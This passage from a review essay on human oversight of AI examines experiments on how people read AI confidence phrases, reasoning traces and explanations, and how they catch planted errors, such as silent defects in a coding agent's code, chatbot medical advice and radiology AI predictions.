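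An overseer could in principle learn how a particular model expresses confidence. Duan and colleagues did this statistically by giving each phrase the value that best fitted a model's record of right and wrong answers. Few overseers have such a record, and what they learn about one model may not apply to the next. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that different models attach to such phrases with a benchmark drawn from 20 human studies, and "possible" again varied the most.

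*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches each level of model confidence to a phrase that people on average read that way, based on a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. This should correct a model that uses these phrases differently from most people, but it can't remove disagreement among readers about what the phrases mean.

### Wrong answers and saying "I don't know"

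Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied wrong answers that had no hedging to warn readers. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle that a character drives. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong, and its answers were specific and confident. One answer gave the character's car as an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio, but she drives an old Toyota.

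In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the three later experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2% right. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

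People seem to have copied most of the answers they saw. Two of the 18 stored answers were close enough to the researchers' answer key to count as right (a green turtle and a mostly white football kit), so someone who copied every answer could have scored about 11%, close to what participants with AI scored.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Many people have had correct answers to trivia questions from a chatbot, and three newer models that the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. Someone who believes an answer is 75% likely to be right has good reason to give it instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments show that people stop declining to answer once an answer is available, but not that they are unreasonable to do so. Nobody has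 yet tested how much this happens when the advice is usually correct, in which case much of the change might be an improvement.

The effect of payment is better evidence that the readers were partly at fault. In the last experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the AI's answer was shown, it appeared automatically beside every question, so paid and unpaid participants saw the same message. Payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14% when people saw the AI's answer. When they didn't see it, accuracy was 27% with or without payment.

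Payment thus recovered about a third of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing the AI's answers. That gain must have come from a change in what participants did, though the experiment can't show whether they weighed the answers more carefully or looked for evidence elsewhere. The cause of the remaining loss is less clear. Some false answers may have been impossible to detect without checking, while participants might have detected others with more effort than they made for 10 cents.

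Even with money at stake, people who saw the AI's answers declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those who didn't see them. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure of being right. The published figures imply an average loss of about 6 cents a question with the AI's answers and less than 1 cent without them.

Other experiments have found that people use advice too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in skill and in how confident they sounded. The participants benefited less from the advice than they could have. The results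 may differ from those of the film experiments because people hold on to opinions they have already formed, and they have none about details such as the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. The film experiments therefore don't show that people generally trust AI too much.

### What average accuracy can show about causes

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to show what usually happens more reliably than any single one can. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers expressed each difference in performance as a number of standard deviations.

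People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss on the second comparison among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later synthesis that covers generative AI, which the first analysis mostly didn't. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the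 pattern from the first analysis appeared again in an almost entirely new set of studies.

The 2024 analysis suggests that how well people and AI perform together depends largely on which is better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

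Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research project. In detecting fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but these averages don't test that explanation.

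The hotel result shows that people made the AI's answers worse on balance, so they must have changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so having a person in charge doesn't guarantee better decisions.

The averages don't show how people ended up less accurate than the AI. If the AI gets 73 of 100 reviews right, people could get 69 right by wrongly rejecting four of its correct answers and accepting everything else, including all 27 errors. They could also get 69 right by wrongly rejecting 20 correct answers and fixing 16 of the 27 errors. A company would need to know which of these was happening before trying to fix the problem.

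Average accuracy also cannot separate message errors from reading errors, because different mixes of the two can produce the same score. If nothing on the screen distinguished the AI's 27 wrong answers from the others, and people had no relevant knowledge of their own, even an ideal reader could do no better than accept every answer and score 73%. The people who scored 69% would then account for 4 points of the 31-point shortfall, and the message for 27. If the screen had instead contained clues that would have let an ideal reader reach 90%, the readers would account for 21 points and the message for 10.

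Comparisons between experiments have a similar weakness. In the 2024 analysis, performance didn't differ significantly with whether the AI displayed its confidence or gave an explanation. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. Experiments that include explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. To find out what an explanation or a confidence score does, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the experiment the same, as Steyvers and colleagues did with their three phrases.

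Average accuracy also usually weights every error equally, but an overseer's main job may be to prevent a few serious ones. An overseer who wrongly rejects four harmless outputs and stops one that would have injured a patient has lowered the system's accuracy but probably done the job well.

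## Experiments on how people read AI explanations and reasoning

An overseer may read a model's reasoning to find out what led to the answer, or to judge whether it is right. In experiments, people have been very poor at telling how one part of a reasoning text led to another. They are better at finding mistakes, at least in short solutions. When they can't check the answer, a written explanation may do little except make them more likely to accept it.

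### Which sentence changed the next one

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave the same 50 questions to 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a school mathematics problem and the beginning of a model's reasoning, with a later sentence marked as the target. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would cause the model to write a different target sentence.

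The researchers had worked out the answers by deleting one earlier sentence at a time and having the model write the next sentence again. An earlier sentence s counts as influencing the target if

M(q, T) ≉ M(q, T without s),

where q is the problem, T is all the reasoning before the target, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases. In every question, one of the four sentences influenced the target and the other three didn't.

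Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or technology didn't help, nor did frequent use of AI. People spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, but taking longer didn't improve their answers, and those who expected to do well scored no better than the rest.

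One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A, an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D, a proposal to understand the components first

The right answer is C. When sentence C is deleted, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Participants saw this alternative as a hint, but it is hard to see how it would have led them to C. Someone who asks where the model got the 60-metre figure would choose B. Deleting B does not change the next sentence in this way, presumably because the model can still read the figure in the problem.

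### Misreading, or nothing there to read

In some of the questions Levy and colleagues asked, nobody could have found the answer by reading, so their conclusion that people systematically misinterpret reasoning text is only partly right. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced this check was "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier, and when the researchers deleted it, the model went straight to its conclusion. At least half of the participants chose a calculation as the influential sentence. An overseer might well want to know why a model rechecks its work, but no reader could have learned that from this text, so by the convention used so far the fault is in the message.

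Other questions did contain usable clues. In one about sheep in three cities, the target sentence is "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants chose an early sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the model repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention removes no information. A careful reader could have ruled it out and picked the right answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep," so this looks like a reading error.

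The deletion method also exaggerates some influences and misses others. The researchers made the models always choose the most likely next word, so that no change could be due to chance. Suppose a model is 51% likely to continue one way and 49% likely to continue another. If deleting a sentence lowers the first figure to 49%, the continuation changes and the sentence counts as influential. If deleting a different sentence lowers the likelihood of the original continuation from 95% to 55%, the continuation stays the same and the sentence counts as having no influence, even though an overseer would usually care more about this sentence than the first.

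The method also couldn't test the sentence just before the target, because the model would write it again if it were deleted. Readers would probably have easily seen many of the links between that sentence and the target.

The problems were also easy. Both models solved all of them and may not have needed most of what they wrote. The links should be easier to follow on problems that a model can solve only by writing out its steps. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other fields, but they tested only school arithmetic.

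Still, the participants weren't just guessing, because on half of the questions at least half of them chose the same sentence. That popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. With 25 such questions, random choices would do at least that well about one time in fourteen. People seem to have shared an idea of how the reasoning worked, probably that each sentence depends on the facts stated before it, but this idea didn't predict the models' behaviour well.

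The same participants scored only 38% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on texts by Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. The difference must therefore come from the texts or the choice of questions. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

### Finding a planted error

Nobody in that experiment had to judge whether an answer was right. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this more directly by planting errors in solutions written by GPT-5. They recruited 50 people through university classes and compared six ways of presenting a solution:

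- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate attempts, with the majority answer
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller subproblems
- a reusable template applied to the problem

The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several passages. Each faulty solution contained one wrong calculation or false premise. Participants saw all six versions of a problem, some faulty and some correct, in random order and marked the step where they thought the reasoning went wrong. On another problem, they rated how much they would rely on each version. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful.

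| Format | Votes for most helpful | Noticed the error | Found the right step | False alarms | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 |
| Several attempts | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 |
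| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 |

The clearest difference is in how often readers located the error. Among readers who marked a step in a faulty solution, 95.5% chose the one with the error in step-by-step text, compared with 57.1% in plans. This is possibly because a mistake in a plan recurs when the model carries the plan out, and readers may mark the recurrence instead. An overseer who has to correct the work, rather than only reject it, needs to know where the error is.

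Participants noticed that something was wrong at about the same rate in every format, between 92% and 96%. Overseers would probably notice less often in ordinary work, because they normally see only one version of a solution, while participants could compare a faulty version with correct ones. Being able to compare versions would explain why participants did as well with direct answers, which gave them the least reasoning to check.

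Lim and colleagues also report that the formats people preferred caused more false alarms. Readers wrongly doubted 7.7% of correct step-by-step solutions, compared with 19.2% of plans and 20.8% of solutions split into subproblems. But the highest and lowest rates differ by only three responses, which could easily be chance. Some of the false alarms also came from readers who said they couldn't tell, which is a milder mistake than marking a sound step as wrong.

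People only slightly preferred plans, which got 13 votes as the most helpful format, compared with 11 for step-by-step text. They were also partly right about what helped them. Step-by-step text got the most votes for making errors easy to detect. Subproblems got the most for showing where the reasoning went wrong, and came a close second on that task.

Step-by-step text also got the highest ratings for reliance and for being easy to understand. Lim and colleagues see a risk in formats that people trust and feel little need to verify. However, the solutions in that part of the study were correct, so trusting them was not a mistake. The ratings suggest that people are warier of answers without reasons. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), direct answers averaged 1.84 and plans 2.64. These were stated intentions, and the study didn't test whether people would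 act on them.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and explanations

The solutions that Lim and colleagues used had about four steps on average. The reasoning text that models write for themselves can run to thousands of words, and people seem to find it much harder to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people five questions about the timing of events, along with answers and reasoning. One group of 25 saw DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning text. A second group saw a summary of that text, and a third saw an explanation that another model had written afterwards. The last group saw short, correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

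Participants rated raw reasoning lowest on every measure of clarity. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they gave it 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.28 for explanations, 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for the program's reasoning. They also found it much more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries.

These ratings measure how clear the text felt, not whether people understood it or could have found a mistake in it. Participants also rated whether the reasoning had major gaps or missing steps, and the summaries did far better than the raw text, at 4.54 to 3.33. Yet the prompt for the summaries specified fewer than 100 words, so they must have left out most of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The ratings may be fair if participants were judging gaps in the argument, but people who never saw the original couldn't know what the summary had omitted.

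Bhambri and colleagues also trained small models on each kind of text. Training on raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, although people liked raw reasoning least. A developer who trains models only for accuracy therefore has little reason to prefer text that people can read.

### Written reasons as persuasion

Explanations can change what people decide even if they contain nothing useful. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 people who screened 48 real submissions to an MIT Solve competition for social projects. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the screeners were experts, 156 came from the wider community, and GPT-4 produced the AI recommendations.

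One group of screeners worked without AI, a second saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendations with written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions. The researchers compared these with the judgments of a separate panel of four experts. A "wrong" rejection therefore means turning down a proposal that the panel would have advanced, since nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

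Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version of the study, AI recommendations improved decisions when given without reasons but not when given with them. The written reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, and as a result they wrongly rejected substantially more proposals. In the 2025 version, both AI groups did better than people working alone, but adding reasons did not improve quality over the recommendation alone.

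Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the newest version, reports that screeners in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. More than half of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so the 75% doesn't measure how often screeners deferred to the AI.

The two AI groups agreed with the AI about equally often but made different mistakes. This is possible because an overall agreement rate doesn't show which recommendations each group followed. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 60 of 100 proposals and passing 40. If one group follows 45 of the rejections and 30 of the passes, and the other follows 50 and 25, both agree with the AI 75 times, but the first group rejects 55 proposals and the second rejects 65.

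Both AI groups had the full proposal and the same recommendations, but only one saw written reasons. Those reasons wouldn't have changed an ideal reader's decisions, so the extra mistakes in that group count as reading errors rather than faults in the message. Changing the message would still be the simplest way to prevent them, since removing the reasons would take less work than training 228 people to resist them.

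Lane and colleagues attribute the effect to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent across the judging criteria. Screeners seem to have treated coherent reasoning as a sign that the recommendation was right. In the newest version of the paper, the researchers add that people relied on the reasons instead of checking for themselves, and so made fewer "productive overrides", in which someone rejects bad advice.

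*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, offers some support for this account. Participants judged AI advice about shift plans with and without explanations. When there was an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, although their decision was about the plan. Yet they accepted about as much advice and felt about as confident as they did without an explanation. Looking at the evidence less doesn't always change a decision, and a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

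*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment than the Harvard one, with a similar result. Written explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more often but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. The paper also reports early signs that the most persuasive explanations might make decisions worse, which it leaves to further research.

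### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Other experiments have found that explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking. In their main task, participants had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Checking a suggested exit in a large maze is slow, but if the AI also draws its route, a person only has to see whether the line goes through a wall.

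Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on hard tasks, compared with showing only the AI's answer. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned a bonus. In another test, participants gave up some of their pay to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow, which suggests that they valued saving effort. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. The payment result from the film-trivia experiment is consistent with this conclusion.

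A calculation shows how this can fit with the Harvard experiment. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and accepting a wrong one wastes an hour. Checking saves six minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes ten minutes. An explanation that cuts the checking time to two minutes makes it worth doing. But if the explanation also convinces the reader that the chance of error is only 2%, checking seems to save just 1.2 minutes, less than the time it takes, so she skips it.

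An explanation can therefore make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary. A drawn route makes a maze solution much easier to check, but a paragraph arguing for a health project's rejection saves the screener little work, because she still has to read the proposal and judge it herself. So the maze and health-project results don't really conflict, although nobody has tested this account by varying both effects in one experiment.

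*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, so describing how the system reached the answer isn't enough. Fok and Weld also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which would explain why so many experiments have found no benefit from explanations.

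Their argument fits most of the evidence here. Readers found the errors in a four-step arithmetic solution, which they could verify, but reasons didn't help screeners judge a forecast about a young project, which they couldn't verify. A study of skin-lesion diagnosis, which DHInsights (2026) describes, may fit too. Written explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but they did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, while laypeople may have been worse off. A physician who reads that a lesion has an irregular border can check the image, but someone without training may have to trust the text.

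The argument could become circular if researchers wait to see whether an explanation helped before deciding that it allowed verification. To test the argument properly, they have to say in advance which explanations make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this by varying how hard the explanation was to follow while keeping the type of task the same.

It also covers only cases where the overseer wants to know whether an answer is right. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan, the overseer may need to know whether the applicant's ethnicity affected the decision, and checking the applicant's income won't tell her. She would have to work out from the text what had influenced the result, and in the sentence-deletion experiment even graduates did little better at that than guessing.

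## Experiments that follow information from the system to the final decision

The most informative studies of whole exchanges between people and AI systems involve members of the public with medical problems, programmers using a coding agent, and radiologists using a program that reads X-rays. Their findings differ on where errors arise.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to descriptions of medical problems as if they were the patient. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.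 Doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten problems, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Naming one condition from the list was enough to count as correct.

The researchers first gave each model the full description and asked it directly for the relevant conditions. They then searched the participants' conversations with the model, and the participants' final answers, for conditions on the doctors' list.

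| Model | Asked directly | In conversation | Participants' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, success fell by 26 percentage points between the direct question and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. The control group mostly used search engines or trusted websites, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots.

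Part of the first drop came from information that participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones description didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These omissions are neither message errors nor reading errors, because the person was giving information to the system. It is also hard to blame the user for them, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, and the model could have asked where the pain was.

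The models made mistakes too. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but the symptoms they both reported were alarming enough to justify a follow-up question.

Some of the first drop may also come from how the researchers counted. They asked the models directly for all the relevant conditions, and a longer list is more likely to contain a match. In conversation, some users asked narrower questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

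The second drop looks like misreading, since a relevant condition appeared in the conversation but not in the answer. However, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Someone who keeps 1.33 of 2.21 suggestions at random has about a 60% chance of keeping any particular one. If each successful conversation contained one relevant condition, random choice would cut the success rate from 69% to about 41%. So roughly 27 points of the 34-point drop could come from people shortening a list without knowing which entries were right. This estimate is rough because conversations varied in length, but it suggests that much of the second drop happened because people had little basis for choosing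 among the suggestions.

Participants could have avoided the second drop by copying out every suggested condition, since wrong answers carried no penalty. But the question asked for conditions they considered relevant, which most people would take as a request to leave out the unlikely ones. A real patient would also gain little from a list that was two-thirds wrong.

Patients usually need to know what to do more than they need the name of their condition, and the models account for more of the shortfall on this measure. Even with the full description, they recommended the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases on average. Participants with chatbots chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. So about 44 points of the shortfall from a perfect score existed before any user was involved, and at least 12 more arose in the exchange between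 participants and chatbots.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it that it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which suggests that people could have got more out of the conversations. But GPT-4o is a poor substitute for a careful human reader, because it may still draw on medical knowledge from its training and its scores didn't predict which problems people would find hard.

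The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. A newer model could reduce the first drop by asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues note that better medical knowledge alone might not help users and could widen the gap between what a model can do and what people get from it.

### Checking an agent's code

Most of the people in the medical experiment had little expertise to check a suggestion with, but programmers can test code by running it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two others, and contained a silent defect, a fault the checks don't reveal, in the remaining two. Participants were told in the instructions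 that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to add up each member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty code returns 50. Anyone who tried such a case, or read the relevant lines carefully, could find the fault.

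Across the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants repaired 28 defects and left 43 in place.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
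| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Most of these participants had made some effort, such as asking the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In another five failures, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result.

Whether the 34 cases are checking errors depends on how much time a better check would have taken. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Suppose five more minutes would always have been enough to resolve it. Half of the code that passed its checks at the first attempt was defective, so the extra time was worth spending if a missed defect would waste more than ten minutes. If only one piece of code in 20 were defective, a missed defect would have to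 waste more than 100 minutes.

Participants didn't know in advance how common the defects were, and one told the researchers that the tasks felt low-stakes. In some of these failures, participants may therefore have been reasonably saving effort. The same behaviour would be much harder to defend in someone approving a real billing program.

The failure rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose. Participants repaired the refund fault in nine of 12 attempts. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Participants repaired that fault in one of 12 attempts. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

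Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.12 after failures and 4.30 after successes.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 3.49 after failures and 4.14 after successes. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they caught. Asking a programmer whether she checked the code more carefully than usual might therefore tell a manager more than asking whether she is sure of it. Monitoring her typing would be misleading, because participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded.

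After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, then did three more tasks. They repaired 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They went beyond the supplied checks about as often as before (91% of the time, compared with 92%). But they produced evidence of the defect in 20 tasks, up from 15, and recognised what it meant in 19 of those 20, compared with 11 of the earlier 15.

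The feedback may have taught people that code could pass its checks and still be wrong. One participant said that after failing a task, they suspected the questions might contain a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant saw the results between rounds.

Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues found that only 10 of 74 earlier publications on people working with AI gave participants such feedback, according to wissen.de's *Max-Planck-Institut*. When people received both feedback and explanations, they and the AI together tended to outperform either alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these patterns.

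Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the mix of tasks differed. Participants also did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If their alertness had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to its earlier level of about 39% instead of falling to 9%.

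### How radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. For some patients, they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the clinical history, or both. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

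Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates towards it but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could benefit from some kinds of extra information.

The researchers then worked out what an ideal reader would have concluded from the same evidence. Some of the radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI's prediction, and their estimates without it served as a measure of their own evidence. A statistical model learned to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologists' estimates and the AI's predictions together. This gave Agarwal and colleagues a benchmark for the radiologists' actual estimates, which they described with the formula

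log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI).

Log odds express a probability on a scale where independent pieces of evidence can be added. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own evidence.

In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists weighted the AI's evidence at 0.26 and their own at 0.88. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

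Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 30% chance of being present, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, multiplies the odds by four. If the prediction is based entirely on evidence she hasn't already considered, she should raise her estimate to 63%. With the weights above, she raises it only to about 40%. But if the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow she noticed, the right estimate might be 32%, which would make her 40% too high. Telling her to trust the AI more would make her estimate more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second.

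Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. When an abnormality is rare, a middling AI prediction may look worrying, but it may reassure someone who has already allowed for how suspicious the X-ray looks. In cases where the fitted model predicted a move in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's prediction raised radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points, while an ideal reader's error would have fallen by 8.5 points. Where the model predicted a move in the right direction but too small, radiologists' error fell by 9.5 points, compared with 20.8 for an ideal reader.

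In the benchmark, these differences are attributed to the radiologists, but the statistical model had thousands of readings from which to learn how the AI's predictions overlapped with the radiologists' own. The radiologists had only read about the AI's accuracy and seen its output for 50 example patients, which probably taught them little about the overlap. The AI also didn't show which part of the image its probability was based on. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

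### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory, based on this error, of when AI advice helps. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, comparing the effect to an echo chamber, in which an AI that repeats a person's view makes her more confident without adding evidence.

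In the theory, a person and an AI system each have a set of clues to a yes-or-no question, and the two sets overlap. Suppose the person has 25 equally useful clues and is right 76.0% of the time. The AI has ten clues, and she already has nine of them. If she gives its evidence full weight, she counts those nine twice and her accuracy falls to 75.2%. An ideal reader would allow for the overlap and reach 76.1%.

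A weak AI can therefore make a person less accurate if it mostly has the same information she does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper from the same group, concludes that it is better to withhold the AI's advice in such cases. But the theory's equations imply that the harm is small. Someone who counts all the overlap twice, but otherwise gives the AI no more than its proper weight, loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone. Distrusting the AI reduces the harm further, because it also reduces the weight she gives to the clues she counts twice.

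Kong and colleagues tested the theory on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment with questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered each question, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. In the 2,199 pairs of answers the researchers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

Double-counting could have had little effect here, because participants already had only a small share of the AI's evidence, by the researchers' estimate about 7% of GPT-4o's and 13% of Llama's. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored this overlap completely, but didn't show how well they allowed for it. The clearer problem was that people used the AI too little, giving its evidence about 28% of the ideal weight. With GPT-4o, they got 85.1% of the questions right, compared with 88.4% for the model alone.

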